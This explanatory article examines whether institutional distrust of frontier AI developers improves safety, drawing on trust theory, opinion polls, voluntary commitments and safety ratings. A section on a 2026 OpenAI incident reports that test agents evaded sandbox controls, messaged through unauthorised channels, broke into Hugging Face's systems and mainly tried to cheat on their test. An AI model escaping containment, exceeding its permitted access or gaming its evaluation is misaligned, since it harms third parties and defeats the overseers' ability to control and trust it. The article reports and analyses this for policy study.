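# Whether institutional distrust of AI developers improves safety

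## Who distrusts AI developers, and what oversight means

Institutional distrust of artificial intelligence (AI) developers means building suspicion into rules and public bodies so that safety does not depend on a company's good intentions. It is directed at frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Supporters argue that somebody else should check these companies because they earn money by releasing models and know far more about them than any outsider does. Critics worry that suspicion gives companies a reason to hide their problems, deadlocks legislatures, or drives development to places with weaker rules. Which of these effects is strongest probably depends on the kind of check and who carries it out.

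Oversight is how outsiders learn how a developer behaves and get it to behave differently. Testing means giving a model tasks that would reveal dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. An audit is broader, with an outside party checking a company's records, security and procedures against a standard or the company's own claims. Disclosure rules require a company to report things it might prefer to keep quiet, such as accidents and poor test results. Licensing requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court makes the company pay for it but leaves the company to work out how to avoid another case.

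These tools require different amounts of knowledge. A court hearing a liability claim examines harm that has already happened, while a licensing authority must judge the risk of future harm, often from evidence the applicant supplies. Testing done only by the developer has a similar weakness, because outsiders who cannot repeat the test must rely on the company's account of the result.

People can support oversight without being hostile to AI companies, and some of the companies ask for oversight themselves. Anthropic (2026) published the first results of an opinion survey called the Anthropic Public Record alongside its own proposals for mandatory independent testing, transparency requirements and a government power to stop or recall dangerous systems.

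### The Hugging Face breach

The subject became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were taking an internal test of their hacking ability as agents, meaning that they carried out long tasks on their own. They had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, and entered both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed any of this. The agents were mostly looking for ways to cheat on the test, and they persisted longest on problems that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

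The dates bear most directly on distrust because Hugging Face told the public about the breach before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11, and Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19. Its investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and the company announced its part on July 21. OpenAI also acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent's messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July had not understood what these signs meant.

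OpenAI could not disclose what it had not noticed, so none of this amounts to concealment. The episode gives more reason to doubt OpenAI's competence at monitoring its own systems than its honesty, and a rule that only required developers to report known incidents would not have brought this one to light any sooner. OpenAI later published a full technical report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. But as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out, OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Those dates exclude the missed signs in May and the late detection.

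### What would count as safer

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and listed the steps it was taking in response. Judging such steps, or the effect of any oversight, requires knowing what counts as an improvement. A safety outcome is a change in harm or in the risk of harm, and much of what people cite as progress does not meet that definition.

The best evidence of improved safety is a fall in the number or size of incidents, provided that people look for them equally hard before and after. This matters because better monitoring turns up more incidents, and a company that stops looking will appear to improve. The next best evidence is that someone has found and fixed a fault, which removes one known route to harm but doesn't show how many others remain. New safeguards are weaker evidence because they may be in place and still fail. New rules are weaker still, because companies can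 evade them and officials can neglect to enforce them, and promises are the weakest evidence.

OpenAI's response contains several of these grades. Quarantining the weights (the trained parameters) of the model chiefly responsible and delaying some training runs are actions already taken. More isolated test environments and additional monitoring are safeguards whose effect nobody could yet know in August 2026. OpenAI also promised to slow the growth of capabilities "when needed". A fix ranks below a fall in incidents because it may not hold. In early July, OpenAI's security team blocked one route that the agents were using, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, but by July 8 the agents had regained access to the internet.

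### Opinions, officials and rules

Discussions of distrust often conflate public opinion, the stance of regulators and the content of rules. Public opinion is what people report when asked. A regulator's stance shows in conduct, such as whether officials accept a company's summary of its tests or demand the underlying data. Institutional distrust is built into the rules and applies regardless of how anyone feels, just as a bank must undergo an audit even if the auditor thinks well of the banker. Each can exist without the others. A wary public may have lax regulators, and a regulator on friendly terms with an industry may still have to administer a strict law. An opinion poll therefore cannot establish how much oversight a country has or whether it works.

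A poll can easily blur the differences between lack of trust, distrust and cynicism. Someone who lacks trust in a company may have no expectation of it either way, as with most strangers. Someone who distrusts a company expects it to fail to act as they need in a particular matter. Distrust is therefore the counterpart of trust in the political theorist Russell Hardin's account, where trust also concerns a particular party and a particular matter. A cynic expects nearly everyone to fail them, regardless of how those people behave. Information can win over people who merely lack trust, and a good record can win over people who distrust, but a company that faces only cynics gains nothing by behaving better.

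### How much distrust there is

Three American surveys covered both AI companies and the federal government. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Anthropic commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey people aged 16 and over. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives data from the polling company Morning Consult, including "net trust", the share who trust minus the share who do not.

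| Survey | Sample and date | What respondents judged | AI companies | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 17–23, 2026 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and in government to regulate it effectively | 59% little or none | 67% little or none |
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans, November 1 – December 11, 2025 | Trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trust | 20% trust |
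| Laughlin | 1,048 US adults, May 6, 2026 | Trust to use AI responsibly | Net −14 | Net −28 |

The 59% figure combines 38% who had "not too much" confidence in AI companies with 21% who had none, and only the second answer is plainly distrust. Another 25% had "some" confidence, and 8% had more than that. The 15% in Anthropic's survey was the lowest figure for any institution on the list, a result unfavorable to AI companies. But the remaining 85% includes people who answered "don't know" or skipped the question. The question was also about authority over the technology, which a person might refuse even to a company that seemed perfectly careful.

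When pollsters ask about particular developers, the most common response is often to have no opinion. Laughlin reported that in March and April 2026, 73% of American adults had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, and 44% had none on OpenAI. People who do have views seem to distinguish between companies rather than distrust them all equally. The Harris Poll's reputation ranking of 100 highly visible brands put Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th, according to Axios.

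Other polls often cited in this debate cover related subjects, not trust in AI developers specifically. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, but the question covered all businesses, most of which do not develop AI. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys on attitudes to the technology itself and found more negative than positive views in each, although the percentages varied considerably with the wording. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

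All three surveys in the table came before the Hugging Face breach, so their results are not a reaction to it. Opinion did not clearly worsen afterwards. In February, 63% of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, the figure was 64% in a differently worded poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) recorded an improvement, from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in September to 46% and 45% in early October.

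### Distrust of government, and of whoever governs

Many of the people who doubt the companies also doubt the government that would oversee them. Gottfried and colleagues did not publish the overlap, but if 59% lack confidence in companies and 67% lack confidence in government, then between 26% (59 + 67 − 100) and 59% lack confidence in both.

Americans trusted government slightly more than AI companies in Anthropic's survey, but much less in Morning Consult's. The wording may explain the difference, since Anthropic asked who should make decisions about AI and Morning Consult asked who would use it responsibly. People can want government to set limits for others without wanting it to operate the technology. In Anthropic's survey, 71% said government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, more than three times the share who trusted the federal government to make decisions about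 it. Independent experts were the most trusted group Anthropic reported, at 43%.

Party loyalty explains part of the distrust. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Distrust of the companies moved the same way by smaller amounts, rising from 59% to 65% among Democrats and falling from 60% to 53% among Republicans, which left the national figure unchanged. Both parties were judging the same companies with the same safety record, so at least some of this distrust must be a response to politics, and a developer could not reduce that part by making its models safer.

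### Other countries

In a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in 30 countries in March and April 2025, Americans were the least likely to trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which drew on the survey, reports that only 31% of Americans had this trust, compared with an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore. The share was 39% in Britain and 40% in Canada. The American figure depends on the question, however. When Pew asked in the same year about regulating AI "effectively", 44% of Americans expressed trust and 47% distrust.

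Trust in products follows a similar pattern. Net trust in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which Morning Consult tracks in 28 countries, was 72.5 in India and 59.6 in Vietnam but 18.0 in the United States, 11.2 in Britain, 6.7 in Australia and 3.0 in Canada. The country figures support only a weaker version of Laughlin's conclusion that distrust is almost entirely confined to the English-speaking developed world. Sweden and the Netherlands scored slightly below Britain, and Japan, at 21.0, was much closer to the United States than to India.

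### Rising use without rising trust

Americans are using chatbots more even though trust has stayed low. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the question slightly in between. The evidence that trust fell over the same period is weaker. Morning Consult's average net trust in ten AI brands rose to about 12 in October 2025, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026, which was still above its level at the start of 2025. Gallup's measure also fell in 2026 but remained higher than in 2023 and 2024.

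This weakens one route by which distrust might make developers more careful. A company loses little income when customers distrust it but keep using its products, so the pressure has to come from rules instead. Demand for such rules does not seem to depend on distrust. About 6% of the people in Anthropic's survey used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted AI companies more than the general public did, but 74% of them wanted government involved.

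## When distrust of a developer is well grounded

Distrust of a developer is well grounded when the developer's actual incentives, competence and record justify it. Opinion polls cannot establish this, because they measure only how many people distrust AI companies. Hardin's theory of trust helps in assessing incentives because it focuses on the people whose interests a company has its own reasons to protect.

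### Trust as encapsulated interest

Hardin treats trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. In *Trust in Society*, the sociologist Karen Cook gives the example of trusting someone to manage her money and perhaps feed her cat, but not to look after her child. Similarly, a person may reasonably trust OpenAI to keep ChatGPT running but distrust it when it comes to containing its experimental agents.

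In Hardin's account, A expects B to do X because B has its own reason to take A's interests into account, so B's interests come to include, or "encapsulate", A's. Usually the reason is that B wants their dealings to continue. As Hardin puts it in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), "You value the continuation of our relationship" (quoted by InterPARES Trust, an archival research project). B may also care about A so much that A's welfare matters to B directly, as between parents and children.

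This account excludes both help that B gives purely because it is right and obedience under threat. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, repeats Hardin's example of someone holding a gun to another person's head. The gunman can be nearly certain of what the victim will do, so trust is irrelevant. For the same reason, a developer's compliance with an order it cannot refuse is poor evidence of how it would behave without the order.

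Distrust can also be well grounded when a developer lacks competence, because a company may have every reason to protect someone and still lack the skill to do it. The Hugging Face breach is an example, since OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from it.

Hardin also separates trust, A's attitude, from trustworthiness, a quality of B. Cook suggests that much of the public worry about declining trust is about people and institutions that do not deserve trust. A publicity campaign that raised trust in a developer without changing its conduct would leave the public more exposed. Trustworthiness is the thing worth increasing, but a continuing relationship produces it only under fairly demanding conditions. B must stand to lose more from A's departure than it gains by neglecting A, and A must be able to notice the neglect and do something about it.

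### Whose interests a developer has reason to protect

These conditions hold to very different degrees for the people a frontier developer affects.

| Party | What the developer loses by neglecting them | Can they detect neglect? | Can they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users | Subscriptions and usage fees | Bad answers and outages, yes; skipped safety tests, no | Yes, usually to a rival with similar incentives |
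| Investors | Money for the next model | Partly, through accounts and board seats | Yes, by selling or withholding new money |
| Government customers | Contracts and official support | Better than most, if they test models themselves | Yes, and they also have legal powers |
| Employees | Scarce skills | Yes, in their own area of work | Yes, at some cost in pay and shares |
| Competitors | Cooperation on common standards | Early releases, yes; internal practice, rarely | No, but they can lower their own standards |
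| Bystanders | Damages and reputation, if someone traces the harm | The harm, often; its source, less often | No |
| Future people | Nothing directly | No | No |

Paying users have leverage only over what they notice, and even then a company's interest in keeping them can work against their welfare. For example, a distressed person who talks to a chatbot for hours every day is a loyal customer in commercial terms. The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide, has sued OpenAI, alleging that it removed safeguards over time. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general have sued the company over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Courts have yet to settle these allegations. But a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade developers' safety practices,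 argued that some of the worst harms so far across the industry come from models that please and obey their users too well.

Investors in a developer can lose no more than the value of their stake. They have good reason to worry about a scandal that would halve the share price, but less reason to distinguish between an accident that bankrupts the company and one that does a hundred times more damage.

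Governments have the strongest position, though much of it comes from power. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" after the US government asked it to, so that officials could assess the model. As customers, governments may also want things that endanger others. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic gave up the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A developer that fully complied would have been less trustworthy to the people under surveillance.

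Employees see more than any outsider, and a developer that loses them loses skills its rivals want. Agreements that restrict what employees may say weaken the protection they provide. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Competitors are a harder case because a developer usually gains when a rival has a setback, though a developer that cuts corners risks its rivals doing the same.

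Bystanders can't protect themselves by ending their relationship with a developer, because they have none. People whose photographs Grok users turned into nude images may never have dealt with xAI, the company that made Grok. Sometimes no one involved can trace a harm to its source, either. Hugging Face noticed its intruders without knowing whose agents they were. An interviewer pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the company's possible role in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's system. If the developer cannot tell, the victims' relatives have little chance of finding out.

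Future people cannot notice neglect, complain or sue. A company may still protect them out of conscience, but Hardin's account offers no reason to count on it. Where protecting them costs money, the company has an incentive to neglect them, so distrust has some basis even without evidence of bad intentions.

### Releasing a model before testing is finished

Suppose a developer has a new model ready and a rival is about to launch, but outside testers need three more weeks to check the model's hacking ability. If the developer waits, it loses three weeks of sales and perhaps the lead. If it releases now, investors probably gain, and users get a better product sooner but cannot tell that a test is incomplete. Staff who work with the testers know what is missing and may object, as might a government customer that runs its own tests. The rival may respond by shortening its own testing. The owners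 of computers that the model might help someone attack carry much of the risk, and they do not know that anyone is making a decision.

Distrust of the developer in this matter is well grounded, even if its managers are decent people, because most of the parties with leverage gain from an early release. It would not be well grounded if the unfinished test were for a fault that deletes customers' files. Customers would notice within hours and many would leave, so the developer has a strong reason to wait. Whether a company deserves trust can therefore differ between two tests in the same week.

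The risk may also begin before public release, because developers use new models internally first, when no customer can punish carelessness. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to internal use, and it acknowledged that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks before such use. The Institute had finished collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, several weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. That breach confirmed that a model can do harm before any customer has it, though earlier outside testing might not have prevented it, since the agents escaped during a test.

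### Reliability, goodwill and commitment

Some philosophers think Hardin's account describes something less than trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* illustrates the objection with a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. Hardin's account would make him trustworthy because he values the relationship and takes most of their interests into account, even though he ignores their interest in not being the objects of fantasies they know nothing about. The women would not consider him trustworthy if they knew his reason, and the entry concludes that Hardin's account captures only reliability.

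For many public purposes, reliability is enough. People who live beside a chemical plant care more about whether it leaks than about its owner's motives. Cook, Hardin and Levi argue in *Cooperation Without Trust?* that monitoring, enforceable contracts and concern for reputation often secure cooperation better than faith in anyone's character, an idea that goes back to David Hume and James Madison. But the example of the employer shows a weakness in relying on a company's interests. Those interests protect people only in matters they can see, and the protection may end when the interests change, for instance because a rival has pulled ahead.

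The philosopher Annette Baier offers an alternative account that bases trust on goodwill. She points out that people feel betrayed when someone they trusted lets them down, but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks, and she attributes the difference to the goodwill they expected from the person. Critics reply that people trust strangers without assuming any goodwill, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

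Katherine Hawley bases trust on commitment. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, whatever their motive. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but will probably fail to meet it, and so to decline to rely on them. This account suits companies because it does not require them to have feelings. It also explains why people are angrier at a developer that abandons a safety promise than at one that never made it. The account is weaker where a commitment is only implied, because that gives little indication of what a company will do.

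Goodwill is hard to judge in a company because the evidence must come from the people who run it and the rules that bind them, and both can change. Cook describes a related difficulty, which the scholars Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta call the "secondary problem of trust": one has to decide whether signs of trustworthiness are genuine before relying on them. A sign is more convincing when an untrustworthy company would lose a lot by imitating it. Giving up a Pentagon contract sacrifices revenue, which publishing a mission statement does not, so it is fairly good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is weaker evidence about whether the company would delay a release.

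A developer's charter protects the public only to the extent that someone can enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI are public-benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to do this, so the status gives no remedy to anyone else. Internal bodies can add a check. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, must approve certain risk assessments alongside the board. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override it.

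### Karpf's case against relying on sincerity

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them whenever they get in its way.

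Karpf applies this to Amodei's offer to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's engineers and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He thinks the arrangement would resemble the one between Enron, the energy company, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited it before it collapsed.

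Hardin's account, however, suggests that if mandatory safety testing benefits Anthropic, the company has a lasting reason to support it, which may be more dependable than its chief executive's conscience. The important questions are whether the testing reduces risk and whether rivals could pass it on fair terms. The share sale also proves less than Karpf suggests. Someone who sincerely believed that a careful company should stay at the frontier would keep raising money, because one company's delay might not slow the others. Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's plan includes mandatory outside evaluation, and Anthropic has separately proposed giving the government power to stop dangerous systems.

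Even so, the belief that a careful company should stay ahead is very convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily test it. Karpf is most persuasive about evaluators who stay only as long as the company wants them. A company's sincerity may affect what it proposes, but it is a weak basis for deciding how closely to check it, especially when Amodei himself warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom.

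### The record of voluntary commitments

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company met each one. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, which a thief could use to run a model without its safeguards. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

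What the companies disclosed roughly fits their incentives. Every company reported what its models could do, which also advertises them, while only Anthropic disclosed a program for detecting insider threats. Incentives explain less well why eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, since a company that offers such rewards gains by publicising them.

A low score in this study justifies a lack of trust more clearly than it justifies distrust, because a zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and some secrecy about security is prudent. The scoring was generous in places. Companies that made no image or audio models still received points for watermarking, and Meta received a point for protecting children although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting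 some child exploitation. The researchers could not determine whether the commitments had changed companies' behaviour, and the White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a more direct test, because the company changed it when compliance was likely to become more burdensome. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. It dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge had always been conditional. The original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended the exception to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

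Anthropic's staff seem to have described the pledge more firmly. One commenter in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had said the policy bound the company. The post itself accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

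Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

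The revision did not lower the safeguards already in place, including those Anthropic had activated in May 2025 against chemical and biological weapons. It added public risk reports every three to six months, which also cover some models the company uses only internally. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0, so anyone holding the company to its policy has to check which version applies.

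Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it reached the higher levels where a pause seemed most likely. That is different from releasing a model in breach of the pledge, but the difference is small for someone who was counting on a pause. The episode gives good grounds to distrust any developer's promise to stop alone while its rivals continue, because keeping it would require a large sacrifice from the developer and mainly protect bystanders and future people. It gives much weaker grounds for thinking Anthropic's commitments are worthless, since the policy led the company to build safeguards that it has kept.

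Other developers have retreated as well. According to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework lets it adjust requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has weakened its own.

### Differences between developers

The Institute's ratings, published in July 2026, are the newest broad comparison. Seven experts graded nine companies, and the overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

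| Developer | White House indicators met, to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Overall score, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Current harms | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 | B− | B |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 2.01 | C | C− |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not scored | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | 0.87 | C− | D− |
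| xAI | Not scored | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | 0.33 | F | F |

The gap between the top three and the bottom three is wide enough to take seriously, but the order within the leading group is less informative. The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its experts weighted the evidence using their own judgment. They relied on public information and a survey that only five companies answered, and they could not verify what companies told them. Chinese companies may also look worse than they are, because they follow laws and draft standards more than voluntary pledges. Most importantly, the experts mainly graded companies' practices rather than safety outcomes. For example, the Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in the same month that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

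The reasons for distrust also differ in kind from one developer to another. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and Grok had already produced sexual images of minors. DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework, so outsiders have little to judge them by. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against executives' wishes. OpenAI has broad outside testing, but its co-founder Greg Brockman helped fund a political group that opposes AI regulation, which is a reason to doubt the company's support for oversight more than its technical work. Anthropic scores best on governance, but the same reviewers criticised it for its military work and for retreating from its position on pausing.

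Distrusting all nine developers equally would ignore these differences and weaken the incentive to be open. OpenAI's admission that outside testing finished late counts against it, but companies that disclosed nothing about the timing may have done worse.

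## Why checks and balances start from distrust

Ratings of individual developers help a customer choose between them, but a law has to cover them all, including companies not yet founded and good companies whose managers later leave. Liberal political thinkers faced the same problem with rulers, so they tried to design institutions that would work even if bad people ran them. That way, a country's safety would not depend on knowing in advance who was good.

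### Hume, Montesquieu and Madison

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), Hume takes up a maxim of earlier political writers that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" who cares only about his private interest. The designer then arranges the offices so that even a knave serves the public by pursuing that interest. Otherwise people's liberty depends on the goodwill of their rulers, which these writers regarded as no security at all.

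Hume accepts the maxim in politics, though he calls it "false in fact", because he thinks people behave differently in groups. Concern for honour restrains people acting alone, but party members can count on their party's approval for whatever serves it, and they soon learn to ignore its opponents. Majority voting makes this worse, because if self-interest sways only a majority of an assembly, the whole assembly acts as if no member cared about the public. The argument applies fairly well to companies. Engineers who would never endanger a neighbour for money might still help release a model too early if the colleagues they respect most admire them for it.

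In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argues that anyone who has power tends to push it as far as it will go, and that even virtue needs limits, so "power should be a check to power". He therefore separates the powers to make laws, carry them out and judge cases. A judge who also makes the law can fit the rule to the case, which exposes citizens to "arbitrary control", and a judge who also holds executive power can become an oppressor. A kind ruler does not remove the problem, because political liberty, for Montesquieu, includes the peace of mind of believing you are safe, and people can't have that if their safety depends on someone else's mood.

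By this standard, a developer holds all three powers if it writes its own safety policy, carries it out and decides whether it has complied. Williams and Freund make an objection similar to Montesquieu's when they argue that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

James Madison turned the idea into a detailed design in *The Federalist 51* (1788). He argued that each department of government needs "a will of its own", so its members should depend as little as possible on the other departments for their appointment or pay. Officeholders also need the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other departments: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who cares only about his own importance will still defend the Senate against the president, because his importance depends on the Senate's power. Madison regarded elections as the main control on government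 and these arrangements as "auxiliary precautions".

He allowed an exception for judges. They need special qualifications, so whoever selects them should look for competence first. Permanent tenure then ends their dependence on the people who appointed them. Technical auditors present a similar problem, since few people have the necessary skills.

Hamilton took the maxim about knaves directly from Hume. Hume's influence on Madison is less certain, and Zubia (2026) argues in *Beyond Hume* that the common picture of Madison as a follower of Hume is misleading. Hardin reads the tradition as risk aversion about the worst case, without a low view of people in general. The texts support this reading, since Hume thinks most people are better than the maxim supposes, and Madison's remark that angels would need no government implies only that some people are not angels.

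### How sure a person needs to be

The sociologist James Coleman treats trust as a bet. Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, uses three quantities: the probability P that the other party behaves well, the gain G if they do, and the loss L if they do not. Relying on them is worthwhile when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

P × G > (1 − P) × L

This rearranges to:

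P > L / (L + G)

If L equals G, the threshold is 50%, and anyone more likely than not to behave well is worth relying on. If L is 99 times G, the threshold is 99G/100G, or 99%. Someone could then think a developer 95% likely to behave well and still be right not to rely on it, because the expected result, counting G as one unit, would be 0.95 − (0.05 × 99), a loss of four units.

Coleman gives the example of a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the merchant bank Hambros because he needed £200,000 within half an hour to get his ship out of an Amsterdam shipyard. The manager arranged it within minutes, without a contract. If the bank stood to gain about £2,000 in future business, the manager had to be roughly 99% sure of repayment for the loan to be worthwhile. Coleman attributes such confidence to information, which merchant bankers collect constantly because it moves their estimate of the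 probability of repayment well above or below that threshold.

Information of this kind is harder to get about rare disasters. If a developer had released a hundred models without a disaster, and the releases were independent and equally risky, that record would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3% per release, at the usual 95% confidence level. The record alone therefore could not show that the developer had passed a 99% threshold.

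Coleman's rule assumes that people are indifferent to risk. The high threshold comes entirely from the size of the possible loss, so the case for caution is stronger than Hardin's phrase "risk aversion" suggests. Someone who especially feared ruin would set the threshold above 99%.

The rule also assumes that the same person receives the gain and bears the loss, but with AI they are often different people. For a bystander who gains nothing from a model, G is zero and the threshold is 100%, so that person would not voluntarily accept the risk at any realistic level of confidence. A government could add up everyone's gains and losses and reach a lower threshold, but it would then be accepting the risk on the bystander's behalf.

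### When distrust is expensive

Hardin argues that misplaced trust in government can be disastrous, while distrust cannot cost nearly as much. Coleman's formula has a similar assumption built in, because someone who refuses to rely on another party loses nothing except the possible gain. Suppose instead that refusing causes a further loss, C, however the other party would have behaved. The threshold then becomes:

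P > (L − C) / (L + G)

With G at 1 and L at 99, the threshold is 99% when C is zero, 50% when C is 49, and zero when C is 99. The threshold reaches zero because refusing is then as bad as the worst result of relying. For example, if a hospital refused a developer's tool for finding security flaws while criminals were already using similar tools against it, the hospital would remain exposed to those attacks even if the developer were honest.

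*Finding Trust in Government* describes an extreme version of this drawback. If distrust replaced trust altogether, trade would stop, because nobody would hand over goods before being paid or pay before receiving them. Contracts and courts let wary strangers trade, so this is a weak objection to institutional distrust. A government that cannot act is a more serious problem, and Hardin concedes that Madison's design left the American government unable to solve some grave problems. Slavery shows how much harm this could do. The House of Representatives voted in 1846 and again in 1847 to ban slavery in any land won from Mexico, but the ban failed in the Senate both times. The existing situation was already a disaster for enslaved people, so making change difficult did not protect them from the worst case.

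Hardin's asymmetry therefore holds only where people can tolerate what happens if nobody acts. It fits a decision to delay one model by three weeks better than a decision to do without a whole class of models, particularly if less careful developers would supply them instead. Distrust of government can also do harm when the government is the check, because a public that refuses to give regulators any power, for fear of abuse, leaves developers unchecked. *Rethinking Political Distrust* distinguishes the "liberal distrust" in constitutional theory, which scholars usually consider good for democracy, from citizens' distrust of their actual institutions, which it describes as a threat.

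Hardin (2013), in *Government without trust*, suggests that declining trust in government may not be a major problem because a globalised economy depends less on state control. This argument seems a poor guide to AI, where much of the risk falls on people who neither buy nor sell it. Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge*, replies that trust in government may be overrated, but that calling it impossible or unnecessary is an exaggeration.

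### How distrust can justify trust

The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argues that democracies produce trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, independent courts and limits on power act as insurance for people who take the risk of trusting. Coleman's formula shows how this could work. If a check stops nine out of ten failures before they do any harm, the expected loss from a developer that behaves badly falls from 99 to 9.9, and the threshold for relying on it falls from 99% to about 91%. The developer that was 95% likely to behave well becomes worth relying on, even though its character has not changed.

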